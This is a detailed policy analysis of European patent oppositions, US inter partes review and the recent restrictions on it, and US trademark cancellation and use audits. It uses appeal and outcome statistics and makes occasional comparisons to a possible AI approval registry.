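The 1,969 appeals behind these percentages include many from owners whose patents the division had already revoked, so the division could not have wrongly kept those patents. They also include hundreds of appeals that ended without a ruling. The 2.9% is therefore not the rate at which divisions get novelty wrong, or the share of patents surviving opposition that are invalid.

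The EPO Boards of Appeal settled 1,978 opposition appeals in 2025 but ruled on the merits in only 1,236, according to their *Annual Report of the Boards of Appeal 2025* (2026). They dismissed the appeal in 445 of those cases, revoked the patent in 378, kept it in amended form in 235, kept it as granted in 31, and sent 147 back to the opposition division. They therefore changed or set aside the division's decision in 64% of the cases they decided on the merits.

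The quality of the opposition divisions' decisions is disputed. The EPO calculated that 72.4% of the opposition decisions appealed in 2023 stood, which it saw as a high level of agreement. Daniel Thomas, whose analysis appeared on the Kluwer Patent Blog (2024), counted 551 appeal decisions published in the first five months of 2024 and found that the boards of appeal had set aside the division's decision in 64.4% of them. The EPO counts withdrawn appeals as decisions that stand, while Thomas counted only published rulings. A withdrawal is some evidence that the division was right, but the loser may also have settled or lost interest, so the share of appealed decisions that were right probably lies between what the two counts suggest.

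In 2023, the European Patent Office's opposition divisions revoked about 36 of every 100 patents they ruled on and kept 64 in some form. Parties appeal 42 of every 100 decisions. In 2025, the boards of appeal revoked a patent that the division had kept in about 19% of appeals. At that rate, 42 appeals would lead to about 8 more revocations, so roughly one in eight patents that survive opposition is revoked on appeal. The boards restore a revoked patent in 1.5% of appeals, which amounts to fewer than 2% of the patents that the divisions revoke. These estimates combine figures from different years and assume that the rates hold steady, but they have been fairly steady.

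By the boards' standard, the divisions keep patents they should revoke far more often than they revoke patents they should keep. The size of the gap is less certain than it looks in the table. The last row corresponds to about 30 patents, close to the 31 that the boards kept exactly as granted, so the office may be leaving out patents that the boards restored with narrower wording. If so, the real number of wrong revocations is higher. It can't exceed 266, or about 13% of the appeals, which is the number of patents the boards kept in any form after changing the division's decision.

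The count of 31 makes patent owners' results look worse than they are because, as Mewburn Ellis point out, it leaves out many of their wins. If the opposition division upholds a patent and the boards of appeal then reject the opponent's appeal, the case is recorded as "dismissed". In 2024, owners won completely in 20.9% of appeals and partly in 27.7%.

The boards of appeal have the last word, but they can be wrong, so a reversal doesn't necessarily prove that the opposition division made a mistake. Still, the European Patent Office has a good reason to limit the measures to cases under the 2020 rules. Those rules make it hard to bring new material on appeal, so the boards and the division have usually judged much the same evidence and the same versions of the patent.

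The grounds also differ in how often they lead to disagreement. The boards rarely disagree about novelty, which an examiner decides by checking whether a single earlier source already shows the whole invention. Obviousness requires a judgement about what a skilled person would have tried. When the EPO studied 2024 reversals on this ground, it found that disagreement was more likely where the reasoning relied on common general knowledge, meaning what everybody in the field is supposed to know. An AI standard that required "adequate" safeguards would lead to similar disputes.

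Comparing documents is not always easy. Checking for added subject-matter means comparing two texts, the application and the patent, and the reversal rate is still 6.3%. One frequent fault is claiming a feature from a detailed example without the other features it came with. In 2025, panels of patent attorneys and EPO experts reviewed granted patents and found that examiners had overlooked this fault in some of them.

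### What losing a patent changes

Appeals can show whether an opposition was decided correctly, but not whether oppositions are beneficial. Patent owners who lost probably had weaker inventions to begin with, so comparing them with owners who won wouldn't settle the question. Two groups of economists avoided this problem by using a quirk in how the European Patent Office staffs its opposition divisions.

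The European Patent Convention lets one examiner who worked on the original grant sit in the opposition division, but not as chair. Divisions that include the original examiner are less likely to revoke the patent. Whether that examiner sits depends largely on how many other examiners know the field and are available, which has little to do with the patent's quality. Economists could therefore treat the examiner's presence as a nearly random influence on borderline cases and compare what happened afterwards.

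In a 2020 paper in *Research Policy*, Markus Nagler and Stefan Sorg used this method to follow inventors after an opposition. Those who lost a borderline patent filed 20% fewer patent applications over the next ten years. The whole drop was in weak applications, where the search found earlier work that cast doubt on whether the invention was new or inventive. Nagler and Sorg call this a disciplinary effect. Inventors apparently learned that poor patents might not last and applied for fewer of them.

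Fabian Gaessler, Dietmar Harhoff, Stefan Sorg and Georg von Graevenitz studied how the loss of a patent affects inventors other than its owner. In a paper in *Management Science*, they used citations from later patents as a sign that others were building on the disputed invention. Losing the patent raised these citations by 16% on average, with the strongest effect for the least and the most valuable inventions. They think that a licence for a minor invention is often not worth the trouble of negotiating, while the owner of a very valuable one may refuse to license it to competitors. In both cases other firms can go ahead only once the patent is gone.

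Both studies measure the effect on borderline patents, those that were revoked or upheld depending on who sat on the panel. They can't show the effect of revoking a patent that every panel would have revoked. The method also assumes that the original examiner's presence affects inventors only through the result of the case. Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, since a firm can build on an invention without patenting anything.

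The discipline that Nagler and Sorg found might carry over to AI, because a developer that has lost one approval over a sloppy file has a reason to prepare the next one properly. The extra innovation would not carry over, because it comes from ending the patent owner's right to exclude others, and an AI approval gives no such right.

If a patent is more likely to survive a challenge when an examiner who granted it helps judge the case, that is also a warning. Either the examiner knows something useful or finds it hard to admit a mistake, though the studies' results don't depend on which. The European Patent Office (EPO) now replaces all three examiners wherever possible and keeps one of the originals only in fields where it has few experts.

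### Time and money

The European Patent Office finished about 2,900 oppositions in 2025, up from 2,600 the year before. It ended the year with 3,335 pending, down from about 5,000 before the pandemic. Standard cases took 19.1 months on average, against a target of 18, and 51.6% of them met the target.

"Standard" cases exclude those with more than one opponent, a postponed or repeated hearing, or a lawyer added to the opposition division. The most valuable patents often attract several opponents, so the average leaves out many of the most important disputes. Wilson Gunn also notes that the time is counted from the end of the nine-month opposition window, so someone who opposes a patent the day after grant can expect to wait about 28 months for a decision.

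An appeal adds up to two years in most cases, and sometimes more. The boards of appeal have become much faster. Reddie & Grose's *EPO Board of Appeal Activity* (2026) reports that their pending cases fell from 8,280 at the end of 2020 to 2,220 at the end of 2025, and only 10.5% of those were more than two years old. A patent that goes through both stages can still remain in dispute for four years after grant. That delay is tolerable for a right that lasts 20 years, but a frontier AI model would probably be obsolete by then.

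Most of the cost of an opposition is patent attorneys' bills, which are private, rather than official fees. The appeal fee is just under €3,000 under the 2024 schedule, or about €2,000 for individuals and small companies. In the early 2000s, economists put the cost of an opposition at €10,000 to €25,000 for each side. Today an attorney might charge €300 to €500 an hour and spend 50 to 100 hours on the written arguments and the hearing, which gives €15,000 to €50,000 per side for the first stage. Laboratory experiments or many opponents can raise that, and an appeal may cost as much again.

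Each side normally pays its own costs, whoever wins. The opposition division can order otherwise when that would be fair, for instance if one party produces evidence so late that another hearing is needed. The rule protects small challengers from having to pay a large company's lawyers, but it also leaves an owner who defeats a weak opposition with tens of thousands of euros in costs.

An opponent who loses can still attack the same patent in a national court, even with the same arguments, because the European Patent Convention has no estoppel. The €880 fee almost certainly doesn't cover the work of three senior examiners, so the European Patent Office in effect subsidises challenges. Several people can file a joint opposition and pay a single fee, which would suit a group of university researchers or a few small charities.

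### Hidden opponents, crowds and deals

A company named Strawman Limited filed the most oppositions at the EPO between 2021 and 2026, according to *EPO Patent Opposition Trend (2021-2026)*, an analysis by the patent research firm GreyB of more than 14,000 opposition filings. A straw man, or nominee, opposes a patent in its own name on behalf of a client who wants to stay hidden. The client may be planning a product that the patent covers and not want to alert the owner, or may depend on the owner for supplies or a licence.

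In 1999, the EPO's highest judicial body, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, held in decisions G 3/97 and G 4/97 that an opposition is not inadmissible merely because the named opponent acts for somebody else. The convention doesn't require opponents to give a reason, so hiding one breaks no rule. The exception is an abuse of process, such as when a nominee secretly acts for the patent's owner, perhaps to get a friendly decision, or when an unqualified person uses the arrangement to do the work of a patent attorney. Whoever alleges an abuse has to prove it with clear and convincing evidence, which is hard when the client's name is secret.

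I think the Enlarged Board was right about this, at least for patents. The catalogue with the Japanese hinge is the same evidence whoever sends it in, and the division can check it. The drawback is that nobody can tell whether one company is behind several oppositions to the same patent, or what share of all oppositions comes from a few large firms. AI researchers might value the same protection, since many need a developer's permission to use its models.

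A patent can have many opponents, and one Novartis patent had 23. The European Patent Office handles all oppositions to a patent in a single proceeding and issues one decision. The owner must still answer every argument in every notice, and the case will take longer than average. But because everyone must file within the same nine months, rivals can't take turns attacking a patent at the office year after year.

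Delay can help either side, because an owner whose patent the division has revoked keeps it in force by appealing, and an opponent can leave a competitor's investors in doubt for years. The office speeds up oppositions when it learns of a parallel court case, and the boards did the same in 39 appeals in 2025 at the parties' request. The boards' preliminary opinions seem to do more to reduce delay. In 411 of the opposition appeals settled in 2025, the party that had appealed withdrew after the board sent its opinion, presumably because it expected to lose. The EPO's *Einspruch* (opposition) page gives user satisfaction rates of 81% for fair treatment and 60% for duration.

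The owner can also pay an opponent to withdraw. While the case is before the opposition division, the office may continue it on its own motion, so a private deal won't necessarily save a bad patent. This safeguard is much weaker on appeal. If the opponent is the only one appealing and withdraws, the appeal ends and the division's decision stands.

In a recent case over a skin-cleansing device, a company called Geske tried to join an opposition after the nine-month opposition period had ended. It had received a warning letter from the patent's owner, Foreo. Only someone already involved in a court case over infringement can join late, and the opposition division ruled that a letter was not enough, according to Legal60's *Rules for late parties to patent challenges tightened by EPO’s G 2/24*. Geske then went to court in Düsseldorf, but the division decided to keep the patent in amended form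 before the papers reached Foreo. Geske joined at the appeal stage, and the existing appeal was then withdrawn. In September 2025 the Enlarged Board held in decision G 2/24 that a company that joins only during an appeal cannot continue the case alone once all the appeals have been withdrawn. Geske therefore could not get the EPO to decide whether the patent was valid, although its dispute over the patent continued.

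## Inter partes review of US patents

A company in Geske's position in the United States would have had far more time. Anyone except the owner of a US patent can ask for an inter partes review (IPR), a trial on whether the office should have granted the patent. They can do so from nine months after the grant until the end of the patent's life. A warning letter does not set a deadline, but a company that the owner has sued must file within a year.

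Congress created the procedure in the America Invents Act of 2011, and the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began taking petitions in September 2012. Judges at the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board hear the cases. But the office's Director, whom the president appoints, can refuse to open a review even if the challenge is strong. Since 2025 the office's leaders have used that power so often that filings have fallen by more than 60%.

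### From petition to final decision

A petition may argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, and it may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications. If the patent covers a folding-bicycle hinge, for example, a petitioner could cite an earlier Japanese catalogue that shows the hinge, but could not rely on an old bicycle with the same hinge unless someone had described it in print. A challenger who thinks the patent explains the hinge badly has to go to court or use a separate procedure called post-grant review, which is open only for the first nine months after the patent is granted.

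Every patent ends with numbered claims, each defining something the owner can stop others from making or selling. A petition challenges particular claims. Since September 2025, it has had to show where each element of a challenged claim appears in an earlier document, according to the law firm Fish & Richardson's *2025 Post-Grant Annual Report*. Challengers can no longer fill a gap by arguing that any engineer would have known the missing element. This makes petitions easier to check, but it also protects patents on things so familiar that nobody wrote them down.

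The petition must also name everyone behind the challenge. In October 2025 the office went back to enforcing this strictly, partly because hidden backers could raise national security concerns, and petitioners can no longer correct the list after filing. A nominee such as Strawman Limited, the most frequent opponent of patents in Europe, could not keep its client secret in the United States.

The owner has three months to respond, and the office then has three months to decide whether to open the review, a step called institution. The law requires the challenger to show a reasonable likelihood of defeating at least one claim. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that if the office opens a review, it must consider every claim the petition challenges.

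Three judges then have a year to reach a final decision, or 18 months if there is good cause. Each side can question the other's expert witnesses under oath, but can demand far fewer documents than in a lawsuit. The challenger has to show that a claim is more likely than not invalid. A court would require clear and convincing evidence, so the same catalogue might be enough to defeat the hinge patent at the patent office but not in front of a jury. Owners may propose narrower claims, but by October 2025 the board had granted only about 15% of these, according to Mondaq's *IPR and PGR Statistics for Final Written Decisions*.

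After a final decision, estoppel limits the arguments that an unsuccessful challenger can later make against the same claims, both at the office and in court. A company facing an infringement suit can therefore lose much of its defence. Estoppel binds only the challenger and those closely connected with it, so anyone else can challenge the same claims immediately.

The two sides can settle at any time. The office may then continue without the challenger, but it normally closes the case without deciding whether the patent is valid.

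The loser can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, but federal courts accept only parties with a concrete stake. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit, lost a challenge to a stem-cell patent under an older version of the procedure, and in 2014 the Federal Circuit dismissed its appeal because the patent did the group no specific harm. A charity can therefore start a review but probably can't appeal if it loses. Nobody can bring an ordinary appeal against a refusal to open a review, because the law makes that decision final.

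### Costs beside those of a trial

Under the fee schedule that took effect in January 2025, a challenger pays $23,750 to file a petition against up to 20 claims and $28,125 for the trial. The patent office refunds the trial fee if it refuses to open a trial. The two fees total $51,875, more than 50 times the European opposition fee.

Lawyers cost much more. The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) asks its members every two years what such cases cost. These are the medians for 2024 from AIPLA's *Report of the Economic Survey* (2025):

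| Type of case | How far the estimate runs | Median cost to one side |
|---|---|---|
| Review of an electrical or computer patent | Filing the petition | $150,000 |
| Same | Board hearing | $355,000 |
| Same | Appeal | $500,000 |
| Infringement suit, under $1 million at stake | Trial and appeal | $450,000 |
| Infringement suit, $1 million to $10 million | Trial and appeal | $750,000 |
| Infringement suit, $10 million to $25 million | Trial and appeal | $2 million |
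| Infringement suit, $25 million or more | Trial and appeal | $3.5 million |

Reviews of drug and biotechnology patents cost more, a median of $750,000 through appeal, and reviews of mechanical patents cost less, a median of $350,000. All the review figures exclude the office's fees and the cost of searching for earlier publications. Only 20 to 35 lawyers answered these questions, so the medians are rough.

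An inter partes review is good value when a lot of money is at stake. In a small dispute, it can cost as much as the whole lawsuit, which also settles infringement and damages, and a company that loses its review pays for both.

Patent owners say that reviews cost them more than they cost challengers. *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB*, by the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patents, cites the 2023 edition of the AIPLA survey. In that edition, four in ten practitioners said that filing a petition costs less than defending against one, and the rest said the costs were about the same. But in the newer edition, only 18% of 60 respondents thought filing cost less, while 43% saw no real difference and 38% thought it cost more. The burden per case is probably similar, but the challenger chooses whether to bring the case. C4IP points out that a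 $350,000 defence may be a whole year's budget for a company with one product and one patent.

### How often patents fall

In 2013 Randall Rader, then chief judge of the Federal Circuit, compared the board's panels to death squads for property rights. Defenders of the board answer that most challenged claims survive. Both sides can find support in the same official figures, because the survival rate depends on the denominator they use.

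USPTO concluded 1,470 petitions in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to its *PTAB Trial Statistics 2025 End of Year Outcome Roundup* (2025). The figures include a small number of post-grant reviews. The office refused to open a review in 644 cases, 302 of them for reasons unrelated to the strength of the challenge. Another 368 settled, 35 were dismissed, and in 36 the patent owner gave up. In the remaining 387, the judges issued final decisions, striking down every claim under review in 250, some claims in 75 and none in 62.

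So the challenger won completely in 65% of final decisions but only 17% of concluded petitions. The figures for individual claims vary even more:

| What 5,051 failed claims are divided by | Number of claims | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the judges ruled on in final decisions | 6,471 | 78% |
| Claims in reviews that the office opened | 10,767 | 47% |
| Claims that challengers attacked | 22,524 | 22% |
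| All claims in the challenged patents | 28,665 | 18% |

The 78% figure matters most to an owner whose case is about to go to final judgment, and the 22% figure to one who has just received a petition. The 22% is somewhat too reassuring, though, because owners abandoned another 1,187 claims during the cases, some presumably because they expected to lose. Including those claims raises the share of attacked claims that owners lost to 28%. The settled cases could raise or lower that share, since an owner with a weak patent has good reason to offer the challenger a cheap licence and keep the patent for use against others.

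As with European oppositions, these shares are weak evidence about the patents that nobody challenged. The office grants more than 300,000 patents a year and concluded challenges to 1,234 in fiscal 2025.

The results were similar in the next six months, from October 2025 to March 2026. The judges struck down every claim in 149 of 244 final decisions, or 61%, according to USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics FY 26 Q2 Outcome Roundup* (2026). Most of these trials had opened about a year earlier, before the office began turning away most petitions, so they can't show how the new policy affects results.

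The board's judges don't lose many appeals, which suggests that they don't make many mistakes. By the end of February 2026, the Federal Circuit had upheld the board on every issue in 75% of IPR appeals, overturned it on every issue in 12% and on some issues in 10%, and dismissed the rest, according to Finnegan's *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics For December 2025* (2026). In 2024, the court fully upheld the board in 184 of 219 appeals (84%), according to Mondaq's *Trending at the PTAB*. It upholds about two-thirds of trial courts' patent judgments, according to Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends*.

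The European boards of appeal changed or set aside 64% of the opposition decisions they judged on the merits in 2025. That is a far higher share than in the American appeals, but much of the gap probably comes from the rules of appeal rather than from more reliable American judges. The Federal Circuit accepts the American board's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, even when it might have decided differently, while the European boards form their own view much more freely. Finnegan's totals also combine appeals by patent owners with appeals by challengers, so they can't show whether the American board more often strikes down good claims or keeps bad ones.

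### Repeat petitions

Patent owners complain most about having to defend the same patent repeatedly. C4IP argues that an owner who defeats one challenger can still face challenges from others. It calculates that defending an electrical patent against three petitions would cost the owner about $1 million if each went to a hearing.

USPTO's *Multiple Petitions Study* (2025) found that 54.4% of IPR petitions between September 2012 and September 2024 were one of several against the same patent. The share was 60.7% up to fiscal 2017 and 49.7% afterwards. Criteria for refusing repeat petitions, which the board adopted in a 2017 case called General Plastic, seem to have contributed to the drop.

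The 54.4% figure makes the problem of repeat petitions look bigger than it is. Sterne Kessler's *Multiple AIA Petitions* objects that it includes the first petition against a patent whenever anyone later files another, even an unrelated company. If a patent owner sues five companies and two of them file petitions, both petitions count as repeats. In the study's data, about 46 of every 100 petitions were the only one against their patent, and 19 were the first of several. Those 65 petitions correspond to 65 patents, so about 70% of challenged patents (46 of the 65) faced a single petition.

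The timing didn't help the office's credibility. *PTAB's Petitions Data Shows Decrease In Multiple Challenges* (Schliep, 2025) reports that the office released the new count on October 8, 2025. Nine days later, the office published a proposed rule that relied on the 54% figure.

Repeated challenges to the same claims by the same challenger would be better evidence of harassment. C4IP cites a 2018 study by Carlson and Schultz, which found that 56% of Apple's petitions challenged claims that Apple had already challenged. The other four most frequent filers did so in more than a third of theirs. Some of this is innocent, because the office limits a petition to 14,000 words and a challenger with several good publications may need more than one petition. But a company as rich as Apple can also afford to try again after seeing how the patent owner defended itself the first time, which the General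 Plastic criteria were meant to stop.

C4IP adds that 30% of the patents challenged in the early years had originally gone to small entities, against 16% of comparable patents. Many may have had new owners by the time they were challenged. The group responds that the chance to sell a patent is part of what makes a small company worth investing in. It also cites research showing that start-ups grow faster after winning their first patent, but the research doesn't cover patents that the office should have refused.

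### Hedge funds and a patent for ransom

In 2015 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass filed more than 30 petitions against drug patents through a group called the Coalition for Affordable Drugs. His fund could profit if the companies' share prices fell. Shares in Acorda, which made the multiple sclerosis drug Ampyra, dropped by roughly a tenth when he filed the first petition.

Celgene, another target, asked the board to punish this as an abuse of process. The board refused, reasoning that nearly everyone who files a petition or seeks a patent does so for money. It later struck down claims in two Celgene patents that the speculator had challenged, and the Federal Circuit upheld those decisions.

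In March 2017 the board upheld four of Acorda's Ampyra patents against Bass's group. Later that month a federal court in Delaware struck down the same claims in Acorda's lawsuit against generic drug makers, even though the drug makers had to meet a higher standard of proof. The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling. A petition can therefore have merit even if it is filed for profit and fails.

The clearest abuse followed a 2021 verdict ordering Intel to pay the patent company VLSI more than $2 billion. A newly formed company called OpenSky petitioned against one of the patents, using much of Intel's earlier evidence, then offered to undermine its own case if VLSI paid it. In 2022 Kathi Vidal, the Director at the time, found that OpenSky had abused the process, and she later ordered it to pay some of VLSI's legal costs. She let the review continue because the challenge looked strong and Intel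 had joined it, and in 2023 the judges struck down the claims. Had she ended the review to punish OpenSky, VLSI would have benefited at the expense of everyone else the patent affected.

### Weak patents in court

Companies that get sued think patent owners are the ones abusing the system. Some patent owners make no products and earn their money from licences and lawsuits. The industry calls them non-practising entities, and their critics call them patent trolls. In the AIPLA survey, defending such a suit through trial and appeal costs a median of $550,000 even when less than $1 million is at stake, so it makes sense for a company to pay an owner who demands $200,000 for a doubtful patent.

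A review gives the defendant a cheaper way to test the patent before judges with technical training. In comments collected by Unified Patents, Ford called reviews a cost-effective check on overbroad patents and said that challengers, not taxpayers, pay much of the cost. A study that Unified Patents commissioned from the Perryman Group estimates that reviews saved more than $5 billion in legal costs between 2014 and 2024. Unified Patents' business is challenging patents for its member companies, so the size of that estimate is open to some doubt, but the claim that reviews save money is sound. Nagler and Sorg's European findings also suggest that patent owners file fewer weak applications after losing a patent.

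A patent's validity does not depend on whether its owner makes products. A university or the creditors of a bankrupt start-up may own a valid patent but be unable to manufacture anything. Limits based on who owns or challenges a patent will therefore always restrict some honest parties.

### Closing the door

The law lets the Director refuse to open a review but doesn't specify when. In 2020 the board began refusing petitions if a court was likely to try the same patent first, under criteria named after the case Fintiv. Vidal limited such refusals in 2022, including by letting a company avoid them if it promised not to repeat its arguments in court.

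Coke Morgan Stewart, the acting Director, withdrew Vidal's guidance on February 28, 2025. Four weeks later, Stewart took over all decisions on discretionary denial, which means refusing a petition for reasons other than the strength of the challenge. The judges were left to consider only the petitions that passed. Stewart said this would free them to work through a backlog of appeals from applicants whose patent applications the office had rejected.

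The new list of reasons for refusal included the parties' "settled expectations", the idea that an owner who has held a patent for years and invested because of it should be able to rely on it. In June 2025 Stewart refused on this ground a petition by Dabico, which makes airport equipment, against a patent that had been in force for almost eight years. The owner hadn't made this argument, and Stewart acknowledged that there was no fixed age at which a patent's owner gains settled expectations. In another case Stewart refused petitions against five patents because the challenger had known about one of them since 2013.

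There is an argument for the policy, since a company that has built a factory in reliance on a patent cannot easily undo the investment. But a company usually has no reason to spend $400,000 on challenging a patent until somebody sues over it, often late in the patent's life. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* (2025) notes that the large majority of challenged patents were well over six years old, roughly the age at which the office began to treat expectations as settled. An old patent could still face review if the challenger showed that the office had made a mistake. Stewart sent challenges to two patents, aged 17 and 18 years, to the judges because the examiner had overlooked an important earlier document.

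Stewart's office refused 61% of the 620 cases it considered between May and October 2025, according to Cook, Sloan and Johnson. RPX, which sells companies protection against patent suits, reports in *AIA Review Petitions Plummeted in Q4 Following Changes Limiting IPR* (2026) that the share of all petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in the second and 23% in the third.

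John Squires, who became Director in September 2025, went further. From October 20 he decided every petition himself, on both discretion and the merits, after consulting at least three judges. Most parties received a yes or no without reasons. Squires argued that a Senate-confirmed official should be accountable for these decisions, and that the judges appeared to have an interest in opening trials because the number they handled counted towards their pay. The accountability argument is reasonable, but it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an unexplained decision that the law doesn't allow anyone to appeal.

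The full effect appears in the official figures:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of petitions that led to a review | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| Petitions refused on discretion | Not counted separately | 304 | 407 |
| Petitions filed | Not given | 1,433 | 395 |

The USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) also show that the office opened reviews in 314 of the 416 cases (75%) it judged on the merits. The challenges that reached that stage were as strong as ever. If the 407 others were equally strong, discretion alone blocked about 300 reviews in nine months. They were probably somewhat weaker, because the office also considered a challenge's strength in its discretionary decisions.

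Squires also cancelled reviews that had already opened. By late May 2026, he had reversed his decision in 24 cases that he had passed on for a ruling on the merits, often because the challenger had read the patent differently in court, according to *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB* (Kass, 2026). In one case, over a lottery ticket patent, he cancelled the review after the judges had ruled for the challenger, who then contested his power to do so at the Federal Circuit. In June, the office waived the 14-day deadline for asking the Director to reverse a decision to open a review, according to *Squires Waives Deadline for Director Review Requests of Institution Decisions* (McDermott, 2026).

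Challengers asked the Federal Circuit to intervene, and between December 2025 and March 2026 it rejected every request. In the main case, Motorola Solutions argued that the sudden policy change was unfair. The court held that a company has no right to a benefit that the law leaves to an official's discretion. It added that Motorola could still challenge the patent in court.

### What the narrowing achieved

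Supporters can point to faster appeals for rejected applicants. Their wait for a board decision fell from about 28 months in May 2025 to just over nine months by April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). The same judges handle appeals and reviews, so the drop in reviews probably accounts for much of the improvement. *Why IPR Slowdown Has Not Led To More Patent Litigation* (Phillips, O'Brien and Chagnon, 2026) found no surge up to April 2026 in patent suits, which might have replaced the lost reviews.

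Critics reply that challengers turned instead to ex parte re-examination, where requests rose by 66% in 2025. Anyone can request one, but unlike in inter partes review, the requester takes almost no further part, and only the owner argues with the examiner. The policy also hurt challengers more when the patent's owner made no products. Unified Patents' *Patent Dispute Report* puts the share of petitions against such owners that led to a review at 64.6% at the start of 2025 and 33.6% in the last quarter. For patents held by operating companies, the share fell from 81.6% to 53.2%. Owners that make no products, which are most often accused of asserting weak patents, kept their advantage and probably increased it, since their patents tend to be older.

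Patent suits may also increase later. They usually follow years of negotiation, so a few months of data can't show whether patent owners will become more willing to sue once they know that a review is unlikely.

### Judges return, and a rule waits

*Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB* (Squires and Duffy, 2026), a memorandum of November 10, 2026, gave decisions on the merits back to the judges, effective November 16. Squires keeps control of the discretionary stage. Petitions that pass it go to a panel of judges, and if that panel opens a review, different judges conduct the trial. Using different judges addresses an old complaint from patent owners that judges who had found a challenge promising would be reluctant to reject it later. The memorandum also withdraws the charge that judges opened trials out of self-interest, which Squires now says has no basis in fact.

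Squires presents the return as a success. The office used its discretion to refuse about 60% of petitions in June 2025 and 15% in September 2026. He attributes the fall to challengers adapting to the criteria he set out in the Magnolia case in May 2026. That is probably part of the reason, but another part must be that companies expecting a refusal stopped filing. The board received 51 petitions in the first three months of 2026, against 135 in December 2024 alone. A low refusal rate among the few who still apply doesn't mean that access has recovered, and the number of filings over the next year will be a better test.

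The office also wants to put limits into regulation. Under a rule it proposed in October 2025:

- a challenger would have to give up its arguments about novelty and obviousness everywhere else before a review could open
- a claim that had survived such arguments in court, or in certain other proceedings, would be closed to review
- the office could not open a review if another body was likely to rule first
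- the Director could make exceptions in extraordinary circumstances

Patent owners' groups say this would make reviews a substitute for litigation, as Congress intended, rather than an extra round of it. C4IP notes that more than 80% of reviews run alongside a court case in which the same challenger disputes the patent. Requiring challengers to choose one forum is a fair answer to that duplication.

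The bar on claims that have already survived a challenge is harder to defend. A court that rejects a challenge finds only that one defendant failed to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. That defendant may have had poor lawyers or never found the Japanese catalogue. If the next company to receive a letter from the owner did have the catalogue, it could not bring it to the patent office unless the Director found its case extraordinary. Ford's comment similarly objected that the rule would protect the office's own mistakes from review.

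The proposed rule received more than 11,000 comments, most of them from individuals who opposed it. By October 2026 it was with the White House, whose officials had held dozens of meetings with both sides, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*. The rule was still not final in mid-October, when the Innovation Alliance, a group of patent-owning companies, urged the administration to finish it, according to McDermott (2026), *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*.

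Congress could settle the matter by passing the PREVAIL Act, which would limit reviews to requests from nonprofits and from companies that face, or could face, an infringement claim. Challengers would have to choose between the patent office and the courts, and would need clear and convincing evidence in either. The bill lapses in early January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it. A final rule would then matter more, because a later Director could repeal it only after another round of public comment, whereas Stewart withdrew Vidal's guidance with a single notice.

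## Cancelling trademark registrations

A US trademark registration rests partly on the owner's sworn statement that the mark is in use, so people who challenge one often raise something nobody at the office has checked, whereas patent challengers ask the office to reconsider something its examiners have already studied. This makes trademarks the closest of the older systems to an AI registry that relies on paperwork.

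A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that tells buyers who is behind a product. A company can use one without registering it, but registration creates a presumption that the company owns it and notifies rivals of its claim. Suppose a company applies to register the name Brightpeak for shirts, hats and boots. A USPTO examining attorney searches the register for similar names and refuses the application if buyers could confuse them. To confirm that the name is in use, the attorney relies mostly on the company, which declares, under penalty of a fine or prison, that it sells all three products under the name. It also sends a specimen, such as a photograph of a shirt label. The office asks for only one specimen per class of goods, and a class can cover dozens of products, so nobody checks whether the company sells boots.

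The company has to repeat the declaration between the fifth and sixth years, and again when it renews the registration every ten years.

The office therefore fully examines whether the name is free, but applies something close to formal criteria when checking whether the company uses it. An AI office that took a developer's word that its filter works would be in a similar position to the attorney with the shirt label. But a company that loses its trademark registration can go on selling boots under the name. A false claim of use also mainly harms other businesses that want the name, while a false claim about a safeguard could harm anyone.

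### How many sworn statements were wrong

Since November 2017 the office has audited a random sample of the repeat declarations. It usually asks the owner for proof of use on two more products in each class. An owner without proof for a product must delete it from the registration, and one who never replies loses the whole registration.

By September 2025 the USPTO had opened 35,942 audits, according to its *Post registration audit program statistics*. All the audited owners had recently sworn that they were using the mark on every product and service listed, or that they had an acceptable excuse for not doing so. Among the registrations whose owners replied, 47.59% lost at least one product or service. The office cancelled 5,107 registrations outright, about 14% of those it had audited.

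Of the owners who had shown use when they first registered, 42.63% had to delete something from their registrations, compared with 67.29% of those who had registered through the Madrid Protocol. That international filing system lets foreign companies register in the United States before using the mark there. In an earlier pilot, the owners of 250 out of 500 registrations could not verify the use they had claimed, according to USPTO's *Post Registration Proof of Use Pilot Status Report*.

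The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, extrapolated from the random audits to the whole register. Its report *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024) multiplies a 49.5% failure rate by the 2.8 million registrations then in force and concludes that more than 1 million may contain false or inaccurate claims.

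That estimate could be off in either direction. The audits cover only registrations that list several products and are at least five years old, and a long list is more likely to contain something the owner doesn't sell. But auditors usually ask about only a few products, so they can miss the unused ones. The newest totals also no longer come from a purely random sample, because in October 2024 the office added audits aimed at suspicious files, as it announced in USPTO's *Changes in Post-Registration Audit Selection for Affidavits or Declarations of Use* (2024).

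Much of this is probably not fraud. Officials told GAO that companies in many countries have long claimed more products than they sell, because a longer list gives wider protection. Even so, the audits give the trademark office an error rate for approvals that nobody had challenged, and neither patent office has one.

### A full case before the Board

The oldest way to remove a registration is to file a petition to cancel. This starts a case before the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, a group of administrative judges inside the USPTO. The case works much like a lawsuit conducted on paper.

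Anyone petitioning to cancel a registration must give their name and believe that the registration damages them. The petitioner is usually a competitor, or a company whose own application is blocked by the registration. Ordinary buyers rarely qualify. In 2025 the Federal Circuit refused to let Rebecca Curtin, a law professor who buys fairy-tale dolls, oppose an application to register "Rapunzel" for dolls, because her interest was that of a consumer rather than commercial.

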